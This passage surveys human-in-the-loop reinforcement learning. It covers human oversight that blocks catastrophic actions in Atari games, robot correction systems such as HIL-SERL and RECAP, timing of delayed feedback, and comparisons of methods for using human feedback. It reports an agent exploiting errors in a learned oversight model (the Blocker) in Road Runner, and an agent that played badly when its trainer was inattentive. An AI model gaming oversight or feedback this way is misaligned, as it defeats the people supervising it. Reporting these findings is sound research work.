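*CueLearner* shows both uses of advice with one kind of feedback model. A neural network learns from the trainer's remarks to predict how any proposed action should change. The system applies the predicted change to the agent's action, feeds the result back into the network, and repeats this until the changes become negligible or it reaches a set limit.

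This guidance stops after a fixed number of training episodes. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 remarks reduced the number of training steps by about a third. In a navigation task where a four-legged robot earned a positive reward only at the goal, ordinary reinforcement learning failed but succeeded with the help of 350 to 500 remarks. It took five to ten times as many "good" and "bad" labels to get the same benefit. A program supplied the remarks in these comparisons. In a final test, the researchers gave 500 remarks themselves in under 40 minutes, and a real robot using the resulting policy got through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

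In other experiments, the correction lasted after training. The original navigation policy passed obstacles on the left and right equally often. After about 500 remarks, the corrected policy passed them on the trainer's preferred side 96 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly more often than before. The environment reward favoured neither side, so an agent that learned only from that reward would have had no incentive to keep to one side once the guidance ended.

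### Blocking catastrophic actions in Atari games

For some tasks, even a single mistake is too many. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could prevent such mistakes while an agent learned three Atari games. They chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe:

- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen
- in Space Invaders, shooting the player's own defensive barriers
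- in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level

For the first four and a half hours, a researcher watched a slowed-down game and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. The agent also received a penalty for each action the researcher or the Blocker stopped, so the method also used the reward channel.

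Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes entirely. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. Blocking an action, unlike penalizing it, still works when the agent has forgotten to avoid it.

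The Blocker could fail, as an earlier version did in Road Runner. By dying at the right moment, the agent could replay part of the first level, where it could score more points than on the second. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait for the Coyote, its pursuer, in the top right corner of the screen. The Blocker didn't stop it, probably because the situation looked too unlike its training examples. The agent had exploited an error in a model of human judgment, much as a policy can exploit an error in a reward model. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

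The human time required is the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The total was this low only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. An agent that already avoided most of them might attempt one in every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of catastrophes would then take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments. They had also chosen catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, which is not always possible, for example when a car is going too fast.

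### Correcting a robot while it learns

In robotics, interventions also show the robot how to recover. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system for tasks such as plugging memory cards into a motherboard. A person first guides the robot through 20 to 30 demonstrations and provides examples of success and failure. A program learns from these examples to recognise a finished task, and the robot receives a positive reward only when the program detects one. The person then watches the robot practise and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse.

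HIL-SERL learns off-policy. Each update uses the action the current policy would take next, even if a person was in control at that point. The system keeps the person's actions in two stores of experience and the robot's own actions in only one. Every update draws equally from both stores, so human actions influence learning more than their number would suggest.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with policies trained to imitate people. For most tasks, the imitation method had as many practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections, but it copied the corrections instead of learning from reward.

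| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

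HIL-SERL succeeded in every test trial on every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, while imitation had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent. Its policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6. Discounting the reward favours policies that finish sooner, whereas imitation does not favour being faster than the teacher.

To measure how much the interventions contributed, the researchers removed them and provided 200 demonstrations instead. The success rate fell to 48 per cent on the memory card task and to 0 on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan, where stepping in halfway is impractical. Without demonstrations or interventions, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks. This is strong evidence that live corrections help with precise assembly, though it comes from one laboratory and from operators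 who knew the system well.

The robot also learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this inflates the value estimates and can make training unstable. A likely reason is that the robot has rarely tried its own actions in the states where the person took over, so the network's estimates for those states are based mostly on the person's success.

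Suppose the agent in the corridor goes Left in cell 3 and the trainer walks it back to the goal. Q-learning then moves Q(3, Left) towards 0.81, which is correct because the agent could have walked back by itself. If the agent could not have returned without the trainer, the same estimate would be far too high, and the agent would learn that its mistake was nearly harmless. *ReF-HIL* (2026) identifies this effect in robot learning, where a later rescue can raise the estimated value of the robot's errors. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly criticises existing methods for treating every step of a successful run alike when a person had to intervene for the run to succeed.

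### Practice and corrections for general-purpose robots

Robotics companies now often start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence improved such a model with a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert who can take over, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The system uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage and label it "positive" or "negative". The robot's policy trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input, which the system always sets to "positive" when the robot is in use.

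RECAP labels every human correction "positive", whatever its estimated advantage, which is reasonable only if the expert always acts well. Each correction therefore guides what the robot experiences and also changes the policy directly. The value estimates are on-policy, so they reflect the mixed behavior of people and earlier versions of the robot. Amin and colleagues accept that an off-policy estimate would be better in principle, but they found the on-policy one simple and reliable.

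RECAP more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. How much the interventions contributed is unclear, because robots learning only from their own attempts also achieved 50% more successes per hour at folding T-shirts and shorts. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot discover new solutions, while practice improves finer points such as speed. A person taking over disrupts the robot's movement, and even experts don't intervene consistently.

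*SimPT* (2026) refined RECAP with cross-fitting, in which a model scores only data it was not trained on, and a filter that smooths out rapid fluctuations. A real robot's success rate at plugging in an Ethernet cable rose from 72 to 96 per cent across 25 scenarios. In simulation, success rose only from 76.5 to 79.4 per cent, so the larger real-world gain may be partly due to the small test.

### What should a robot learn from a correction?

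Several groups have questioned whether a robot should copy the person correcting it. *ROVE* (2026) deals with humanoid robots, which have so many joints that they are hard to steer, and people's corrections are often hesitant or wrong. It uses a learned value function to extract a better policy from these corrections of mixed quality. *BEE* (2026) treats each dimension of a movement separately. If people always correct a robot's height in the same way but vary its sideways position, the robot should follow them closely on height and remain free to explore sideways. With the same amount of practice, *BEE* reached an average success rate of 91.2 per cent on three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5 per cent for a competing method, RLT. *BEE* also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

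RLT, introduced in *RL Token* (2026), leaves the large pretrained model unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust its actions in the most delicate part of a task. This makes practice very short. In *eRLT* (2026), which builds on RLT, each training run took 20 to 25 minutes and 80 or 90 attempts, including about 15 successful warm-up attempts with human help. This speed depends on earlier human work, since the pretrained models had already learned from 99 demonstrations of one task and 800 of the other. In the version of RLT tested in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the operator can also choose which part of the task the robot practises by switching between the large model and the small policy during training. Only the stretches controlled by the small policy are stored as experience.

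*Res-HIL* (2026) uses a person's intervention in two ways. Their movements serve as examples for the policy, and when they step in changes the reward. The robot can then learn from the person's objection as well as their correction. But changing the reward brings back the risks of reward shaping, which methods that only guide exploration avoid.

Software has also begun to replace the person who intervenes. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports an automatic system that reduced human interventions by 57 per cent relative to HIL-SERL on five real tasks and raised average success by 8.6 per cent. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), is designed to adjust when it takes and returns control as the robot improves, and a person can still override it for safety. Like the Blocker in 2017, such a system can do much of the monitoring, but the robot may learn to exploit the system's mistakes.

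## When should feedback be asked for, and to which action does it apply?

When a trainer gives feedback by clicking, the click doesn't show which action it refers to, and it arrives late. MacGlashan and colleagues put the typical delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had usually taken 6 to 24 further actions by the time a click arrived. If the trainer takes over the robot's controls instead, the log can record which actions the person supplied.

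### Matching a late click to a move

Suppose each move in the corridor takes 0.3 seconds. The agent goes Right in cell 1, Right in cell 2 and then Left in cell 3, finishing at 0.9 seconds. The trainer wants to praise Right in cell 2 but clicks at 1.0 seconds. A system that applies feedback to the latest completed move will instead credit Left in cell 3, a move away from the goal.

The simplest remedy is to shift every click back by a fixed number of steps. MacGlashan and colleagues used six steps, or 0.198 seconds, which matches the fastest human reactions. A fixed shift works only if the trainer's delay is steady. In the corridor, shifting back by one move credits Right in cell 2. If the trainer had clicked 0.3 seconds later, the same shift would have credited Left in cell 3.

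TAMER instead spreads each click over a window of recent moves. The designer assumes a probability distribution f for the delay. If a move lasted from time t₁ to time t₂ and the click came at time t, the move's weight is the probability that the delay lies between t − t₂ and t − t₁:

w = ∫ f(x) dx, from t − t₂ to t − t₁

If every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely, the window is 0.6 seconds long. The action "right" in cell 2 lasted from 0.7 to 0.4 seconds before the click. Those 0.3 seconds are half the window, so the action's weight is 0.5.

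The third remedy is an eligibility trace, a record of recent actions that fades with time. At each step, the agent multiplies the trace by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds the newest action. Feedback changes each action in proportion to its remaining weight in the trace. A trace alone gives the most credit to the newest action, so MacGlashan and colleagues combined it with the fixed shift. The table shows how each method would divide the credit from the trainer's click among the actions.

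| Method | Right in cell 1 | Right in cell 2 | Left in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest completed move | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shift back by one move | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Trace with λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shift by one move, then trace | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The TurtleBot had two traces, and the trainer chose between them by pressing different buttons. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. If the trainer took 0.8 seconds to react, the intended action still got about 40 per cent of full credit. For +4, λ was 0.9999, and an action from two minutes earlier kept about 70 per cent of its credit, so a single +4 could reinforce the robot's whole approach to the cylinder.

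Systems that use a window also differ in how they use the weights. The original TAMER adds up the weighted predictions for all the moves in the window and fits that sum to the click. Deep TAMER fits each move's prediction to the click separately, and the weight determines how strongly. In the corridor, Deep TAMER would pull the prediction for Left in cell 3 towards +1, though less strongly than the prediction for Right in cell 2. Warnell and colleagues preferred this version because they thought people direct feedback at individual actions.

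### How much does the assumed delay matter?

Warnell and colleagues compared two assumptions about feedback delay in the Atari game Bowling. Nine people trained agents that gave equal weight to all delays from about 0.3 to 4 seconds. Another eight trained agents that weighted delays by a Gamma distribution from earlier work on TAMER, which rises quickly and then tails off, with an average delay of 0.56 seconds. The agents that weighted delays equally learned better.

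This is probably because trainers waited to see the pins fall before giving feedback. The Gamma distribution puts only about 0.6 per cent of its probability on delays of two to four seconds, while the flat window puts just over half there. The agents using the Gamma distribution therefore learned mostly from what happened while the ball was rolling.

The delay depends on when the result of an action becomes visible as well as on how fast people react, so a designer can't simply copy it from one task to another. A wide window isn't a safe default either. At 20 frames per second, Deep TAMER's window covered about 75 frames, nearly all of which were credited wrongly. This did little harm in Bowling, where few actions per ball matter, but it could do a lot of harm in a game where the action in every frame matters.

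Another option is to slow the agent down. In the Pac-Man study described below, the character stood still after each move so that people had time to judge it. Pausing removes most of the ambiguity but lengthens the session, and a robot that is balancing or driving can't always pause. People can also be late in taking over from the agent, a problem researchers are still working on (*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, 2026).

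All these methods assign feedback to past actions, so none would suit the rewards that Sophie's trainers gave for her next move.

### What does silence mean?

Trainers give no feedback on many actions. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the Advise algorithm with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one button for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they pressed neither button 30 per cent of the time. Every volunteer judged the same moves, and the researchers used each person's labels to guide Q-learning agents through 1,000 games.

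With labels collected under neutral instructions, the agents learned better when they treated silence as "good" than when they treated it as "bad" or ignored it. The same was true when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

Treating silence as approval helped partly because it encouraged the agents to copy competent play. The moves in the videos came from the researchers' own play, so they were better than random. When Cederborg and colleagues replaced all the human labels with "good" for every move, the agents learned significantly better than with "bad" for every move. The result therefore doesn't show that people generally mean silence as approval. An untrained agent in the corridor goes the wrong way half the time, and the same rule would reinforce its mistakes.

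Telling people what silence meant also affected the labels. One group heard that silence would count as approval and that they should press "correct" only when sure Pac-Man had made the best move. On one board, agents using this group's labels averaged 371 points, compared with 413 for labels given under neutral instructions and 354 for no labels. The other group heard that silence meant disapproval, and agents using its labels averaged 410, almost the same as with neutral instructions.

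A more principled approach is to estimate how often each trainer is silent after correct moves and after wrong ones. Suppose a trainer says nothing after 40 per cent of correct moves and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Silence is then twice as likely after a correct move, so it is about as informative as hearing "right" from a trainer who is correct 67 per cent of the time. If another trainer praises 80 per cent of correct moves and never criticises anything, silence is five times as likely after a wrong move. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an algorithm, SABL, that can learn these habits for each trainer.

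Even this approach assumes that the trainer is watching. COACH and TAMER learn nothing from silence, which wastes some information but is safer if the trainer may have looked away.

### Spending a limited amount of advice

If trainers can't comment on everything, someone has to decide which moments deserve their attention. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied this choice with a teaching program that had already mastered a task and could tell a learning agent what to do only a fixed number of times. The budget was 1,000 pieces of advice in Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and 100 in mountain car. They compared four ways to spend it:

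- Early advising uses the whole budget in the first states the agent meets.
- Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters most.
- Mistake correcting has the agent announce its next action, and the program replies only if the action is wrong and the state is important.
- Predictive advising does the same but guesses the agent's next action from its past behaviour.

They measured a state's importance as the gap between its best and worst actions:

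I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

With a threshold of 0.1, the program would give no advice in cell 1 of the corridor, where the gap is only 0.081.

Mistake correcting generally worked best in Pac-Man. When the program and the agent used the same seven carefully designed features to describe the game, early advising had no significant effect, but the other strategies helped. These agents gained most when the program spread its advice over 20 to 100 games. Agents that used a different set of 16 features had lower final scores and gained most from advice in the first ten games. Predictive advising worked almost as well as mistake correcting when the program could guess the agent's moves, which it did about 80 per cent of the time in most Pac-Man tests. In mountain car, the program guessed correctly only about half the time, and the strategy lost its advantage.

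The same amount of advice can therefore have very different effects depending on when it is given. However, the teaching program had access to every Q-value and monitored every step. Torrey and Taylor also tried ten thresholds for each teacher-learner pair and reported the best, which a person training a single agent couldn't do.

### Should the agent ask?

*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) starts from the problem that constant monitoring tires people and removes much of the benefit of having an autonomous agent. Amir and colleagues therefore measured how many states the teacher had to look at, as well as how much the agent learned. Their experiments used Pac-Man, with a program as the teacher.

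When the program watched continuously and corrected important mistakes, agents averaged 3,056 points after 200 games of training. The next best method reached 2,688. But the program had to examine 72,382 states before it used up its advice, compared with at most 6,359 for the methods in which the agent decided when to ask.

Amir and colleagues then combined the two approaches. The agent asked for attention when it judged a state important from its Q-values, and the program decided whether advice was worth giving. Agents learned about as well as they did under constant watching, and the program examined 64,711 states, 11 per cent fewer. Teaching took about 50 games longer. The reduction was much larger, at 92,163 states, for agents that had practised alone for 300 games instead of 100, because they were better at recognising important states.

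Asking when uncertain did worse here than asking at random. Uncertainty meant that the agent's Q-values for the available actions were close together, but close values can also mean that the choice hardly matters. Once the corridor agent has learned the correct values, this rule would make it ask first about cell 1, where a mistake does the least harm. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty to be a better guide in tasks where few mistakes are irreversible, such as mapping new territory, but they did not test this.

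An agent can also ask for feedback when its learning stalls. In SPARQ, the method Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) present in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, the agent asks for a corrective action if its performance has fallen by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It must then wait before asking again, and it can't exceed a fixed budget of requests. They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm picking up a cube.

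| When the agent asked | Final success rate | Share of the query budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every opportunity | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ used half as many queries as asking constantly, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika suggest the task was so simple that help was useful almost anywhere, and they point out that SPARQ spread its queries more evenly and learned more steadily. Their experiment is good evidence that constant asking is wasteful, but it gives little reason to think an agent should ask when its progress stalls.

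In all three studies, a program gave the advice. A program answers instantly, whereas people take time to respond, get tired and dislike being interrupted, so these results probably understate the burden on people of frequent requests. Programs can also be worse teachers than people. Cederborg and colleagues' human labels produced better learning than labels from a program that recognized only one way of winning, because the program marked other good moves as wrong.

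### Volunteered and requested feedback

People who are asked for feedback may also answer differently from people who volunteer it. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested this at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Participants wearing a virtual-reality headset sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot delivered and removed them. The robot's path crossed those of two other robots, and it stopped whenever it came within a metre of anyone.

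Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The question appeared for 21 people after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while another 23 could open it whenever they liked. After the session, which lasted up to 15 minutes, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

People who were prompted gave 9.2 answers on average, compared with 5.2 for those who volunteered them. The prompted group spent no more time on each answer and reported no clear difference in mental effort. Prompting therefore looks like the better way to collect as much feedback as possible.

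Of the prompted answers, 93 per cent were positive, compared with 78 per cent of the volunteered ones. The volunteered answers also tracked people's sense of safety more strongly, with an estimated difference of 1.0 (95 per cent credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). They may also have better reflected how close the robot came to colliding with the person, but that difference was small and its interval just included zero.

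Coroiu and colleagues give two reasons why the prompts may have drawn too much praise. The prompts appeared just after the robot had finished a job, when people may have been pleased with it. The robot also always stopped in time, so its distance was technically "sufficient" even when it felt too close. Asking people about their comfort after a near miss might have worked better. The result is therefore evidence against prompts on a fixed schedule, but it doesn't show whether well-timed requests could match volunteered feedback.

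The robots in this study ran on ordinary navigation software and did not learn from the answers, so we don't know which kind of feedback would have trained a better robot. The researchers excluded four more participants because they gave no feedback. A system that relies on volunteered feedback would learn nothing about such people's preferences.

### What the agent shows the trainer

Feedback also depends on what trainers can see. For *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train TAMER agents to play Tetris over a week. Some saw only the game, while others also saw either a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game or a chart of its uncertainty about each move. The agent counted as uncertain when the current state was unlike those that had already received feedback.

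| Extra information on screen | Feedback compared with no chart | Training time compared with no chart | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 927 |
| Past performance | 165% more | 220% more | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 390% more | 128% more | 645 |

Both charts kept people training for longer. The uncertainty chart drew the most feedback, but the agents trained with it performed worst. The learning algorithm was the same in all three groups and never used the charts, so any effect on performance must have come from the trainers' behaviour. Li and colleagues suspect that people try to improve whatever number they see. People who saw the uncertainty chart spread their feedback over a wider range of board positions, including many that were probably of little use for learning.

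The differences in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in lines cleared were not, so the ranking of the final agents may be due to chance. Still, the study shows that more feedback does not necessarily produce a better agent. Li and colleagues report a similar outcome from an earlier experiment, in which an agent deliberately played badly whenever its trainer became inattentive. That agent received feedback more often than an ordinary TAMER agent but performed worse.

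### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

Trainers also have to judge the results of their teaching. *Assessing Policy Updates* tested this with 280 people, who corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, the system switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections so far. In a control group, where the system adopted every update automatically, only 65 per cent of the updates improved the agent's average score across 18 boards.

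The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference kept the better policy 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who saw the corrected board did so 42 per cent of the time, which is below chance, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse.

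Replaying the corrected board helped people judge whether the agent had improved on that board. They also rated it as better at showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A designer who asks users what they like might therefore choose it, but it doesn't show where the feedback has made the agent worse on other boards.

The system scored both policies with the task's known reward function to find the board with the largest difference. A system with such a function could reject harmful updates without asking anyone. If the trainer's judgment is the only guide, the designer would need another way to choose the comparison, perhaps by finding situations where the two policies act most differently.

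## Which way of using feedback works best?

The same praise can lead the corridor agent to the goal or keep it moving back and forth forever, depending on the channel. Measuring how much the channel matters in an ordinary learning task requires giving several algorithms identical feedback and changing only where it enters. Knox and Stone did this in 2010 with eight methods, including the starting values and Q augmentation described earlier.

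### Eight uses for the same feedback

Knox and Stone used feedback that 19 people had given to TAMER agents in mountain car. They took two human feedback models from this data, one from a typical trainer, whose agent ranked near the middle of the group, and one from the trainer whose agent did best. Each model stayed fixed while a new agent learned from the environment reward using SARSA(λ), a form of SARSA that passes each reward back to earlier moves through an eligibility trace. The researchers added the human feedback model, H, to this algorithm in eight ways and ran every version at least 30 times, for 500 episodes each time. The table gives the results for agents whose value estimates started at about −120.

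| What the method does with H | Channel | Result compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adds it to the reward, with a fading weight | Reward | Better |
| Turns it into a potential over states | Reward | Almost no effect |
| Copies it into the starting values | Value estimates | Slightly better |
| Adds it to Q for both choices and updates (Q augmentation) | Value estimates | Better |
| Feeds it to the value function as an extra input | Value estimates | Worse |
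| Adds an extra action, "do what H recommends", with its own starting value | Value estimates | Better with the best trainer's H, much worse with the typical one |
| Adds it to Q for choices only, with a fading weight (action biasing) | Action selection | Best of the eight |
| Follows it with a fading probability (control sharing) | Action selection | Second best |

SARSA(λ) stores no separate policy, so the experiment did not test the policy channel.

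Four methods beat SARSA(λ) alone on both total reward and reward over the last 100 episodes: adding H to the reward, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. Almost all the methods with better final performance stayed ahead even when the researchers gave SARSA(λ) alone twice as many episodes, so they did more than speed up learning. Only action biasing and control sharing collected more total reward than a TAMER agent using the best trainer's feedback.

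The corridor helps explain why the potential had so little effect. Knox and Stone set each state's potential to the highest H of any action there. If the trainer praises Right in cell 2, that cell gets a potential of 1 and the others 0. The agent then earns a bonus for entering cell 2 and loses it on leaving in either direction, so the trainer's advice about which way to go is lost. Knox and Stone inferred that people's feedback mostly ranks the actions within a state and contains little information about which states are good. They added that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which compares only actions in the same state.

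Using H as an extra input probably failed for a different reason. The value function had only one weight per action for this input, so correcting an estimate in one state also changed the estimates everywhere else.

The weight on H faded in three of the four successful methods and in none of the four that failed or barely helped, so the fading, and not just the choice of channel, may explain part of their success. The results also depended on the initial value estimates. When these were 0, adding H to the reward was the only method that consistently improved on SARSA(λ)'s final performance.

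### The ranking on two tasks

In 2012, Knox and Stone tested the four successful methods again. They repeated mountain car with the same two trainers' feedback and added cart-pole, using feedback from one of the researchers. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both SARSA(λ) alone and an agent that followed only H, on both total reward and reward at the end of training.

| Method | Mountain car | Cart-pole |
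|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
| Q augmentation | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, but beat H only at the end | Full success, with significantly less reward than the two methods above |
| Adding H to the reward | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, but beat H only at the end | No significant difference from SARSA(λ) |

These results are for each method's best weight. The 2010 experiment had also reported only the best of four to six weights, all powers of ten, so it was hard to tell how a method would do with a weight chosen in advance. In 2012 the researchers therefore also compared results across a range of weights. They looked at how badly each method did with its worst weight, how wide its useful range was, and whether any single weight worked on both tasks. The ranking was the same, with no clear winner between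 action biasing and control sharing.

Knox and Stone concluded that methods did better the more directly they acted on the agent's choices and worse the more they changed the updates. Q augmentation, which does both, performed between the two extremes. They also cite work by Sridharan in which action biasing sped up learning in keepaway, a small version of simulated soccer.

### Why leaving the updates alone might help

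Knox and Stone point out that reward shaping, which researchers usually present as a way to guide exploration, does so only indirectly, by changing the rewards the agent learns from. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly, and the agent can still learn accurate values from the results of its actions.

Suppose that in the corridor H is 1 for Right in cell 2 and 0 for every other move. With action biasing, the agent goes Right on its first visit to cell 2. If the system adds H to the reward instead, the praise has no effect until the agent happens to go Right. After that, it also raises the value of turning back from cell 3, because the agent can then collect the praise again. If the weight on H starts at 1 and shrinks by 2 per cent per episode, moving back and forth between the two cells earns more reward than finishing for the first 77 episodes. Under action biasing,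 H adds nothing to either move in cell 3, so praise for a move in cell 2 gives the agent no reason to turn back.

This advantage depends on the praise being correct, since wrong praise can mislead an action-biasing agent for many episodes.

The evidence that Q augmentation is worse than action biasing is also confounded, because the weight on H stayed constant in Q augmentation but faded in the other three methods. An action-biasing agent eventually acts on its own values alone, while a Q-augmentation agent has to cancel H for as long as it runs. The lower reward could come from changing the updates, from the constant weight, or from both. Adding H to the reward did use a fading weight, so comparing it with action biasing is a better test of whether H should influence the updates or only the choice of action.

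### Four methods with a simulated trainer

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in two small games, adding each method to Bayesian Q-learning. Their Pac-Man had a 5 by 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and their Frogger had a 4 by 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and lost 1 for every step.

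The trainer was a program. A person had marked the best action in every state, so the program could label the agent's moves "right" or "wrong". It labelled each move with probability L, and each label was correct with probability C.

The table compares total reward over 300 episodes with the total for Bayesian Q-learning alone, as a share of the maximum possible in the game. A score of 0 means the feedback made no difference, and a negative score means it lowered the reward. Each result comes from 500 runs. The published table swaps the values of L and C for the second and third conditions, so the values here follow the paper's text and graphs.

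| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Inconsistent (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Infrequent (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
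| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Advise had the highest score in six of the eight cases. Action biasing narrowly beat it in Frogger with inconsistent feedback, and both action biasing and reward shaping beat it in Pac-Man with moderate feedback. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gives feedback too much weight, and that in this case the extra weight helped the agent towards the goal without trapping it in loops.

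Action biasing beat reward shaping in all eight cases, consistent with Knox and Stone's conclusion, but by only 0.01 to 0.14. Control sharing came last every time, although it had tied for first in 2012. The two versions of control sharing had different rules for handing control back to the agent. In Knox and Stone's experiments with a finished H, the influence of H shrank with every episode. In Griffith and colleagues' version, each label added 1 to the influence of feedback on that move, each time step without a label removed 0.001, and the agent followed the feedback completely whenever the value was 1 or more. After five labels for the same move, the agent would have to wait another 4,000 steps before it could choose for itself again. With nearly half the labels wrong, it was following bad advice most of that time.

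Differences within a channel can be larger than differences between channels. Advise and action biasing both influence the agent's choice of actions without changing its Q-values. With ideal feedback in Pac-Man, they differed by 0.19, while action biasing and reward shaping differed by 0.04.

Much of Advise's advantage came from how it set the strength of the feedback. The researchers gave Advise the true value of C in each condition, but they tuned the other three methods for ideal feedback and kept those settings throughout. When C was 0.55, the labels were nearly worthless and Advise used this value to give them almost no weight, so its scores there are close to 0. Action biasing with a weight of 0 would have done about as well. In a separate test, Griffith and colleagues found that 0 was the best of three weights for inconsistent feedback. A weight of 1,000 helped in Pac-Man with moderate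 feedback but did great harm when the labels were inconsistent.

Reward shaping could also trap the agent in an endless loop, a problem the corridor agent shares. In Frogger, this could happen with any bonus above 1 per label, so the researchers had to keep the bonus at 1. In Pac-Man they could use 100, because the ghost eventually chased Pac-Man away whenever it began moving back and forth between two cells.

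They also tried a 6 by 6 Frogger with four cars and 33,360 labelled states. Advise still learned faster than Bayesian Q-learning alone, while the other three methods made almost no difference. Learning took far longer in the larger game, and with the three methods' old settings, the influence of the feedback faded too soon. A designer could fix this by retuning them, but Advise did not need retuning.

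### Guidance as well as reward

It is hard to change how a live trainer gives feedback without also changing the feedback itself. Thomaz and Breazeal found significant improvements on several measures when Sophie's trainers could point to an object as well as give rewards. Training attempts fell by an average of 30 per cent with expert teachers and 49 per cent with non-experts.

Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this comparison on a real robot. A seated Nao humanoid had to look at an object, pick it up and drop it into the correct one of two cups. All its reward came from the trainer. In some sessions the trainer could also click on an area of the table or one of the robot's shoulders, which limited the robot to between two and five relevant actions. The researchers used a simple description of the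 objects, with 360 possible states, and a more detailed one, with 6,480.

| Possible states | Input from the trainer | Training time | Actions taken | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | Reward only | 18 minutes | 135 | 22 |
| 360 | Reward and guidance | 14 minutes | 82 | 11 |
| 6,480 | Reward only | 55 minutes | 367 | 69 |
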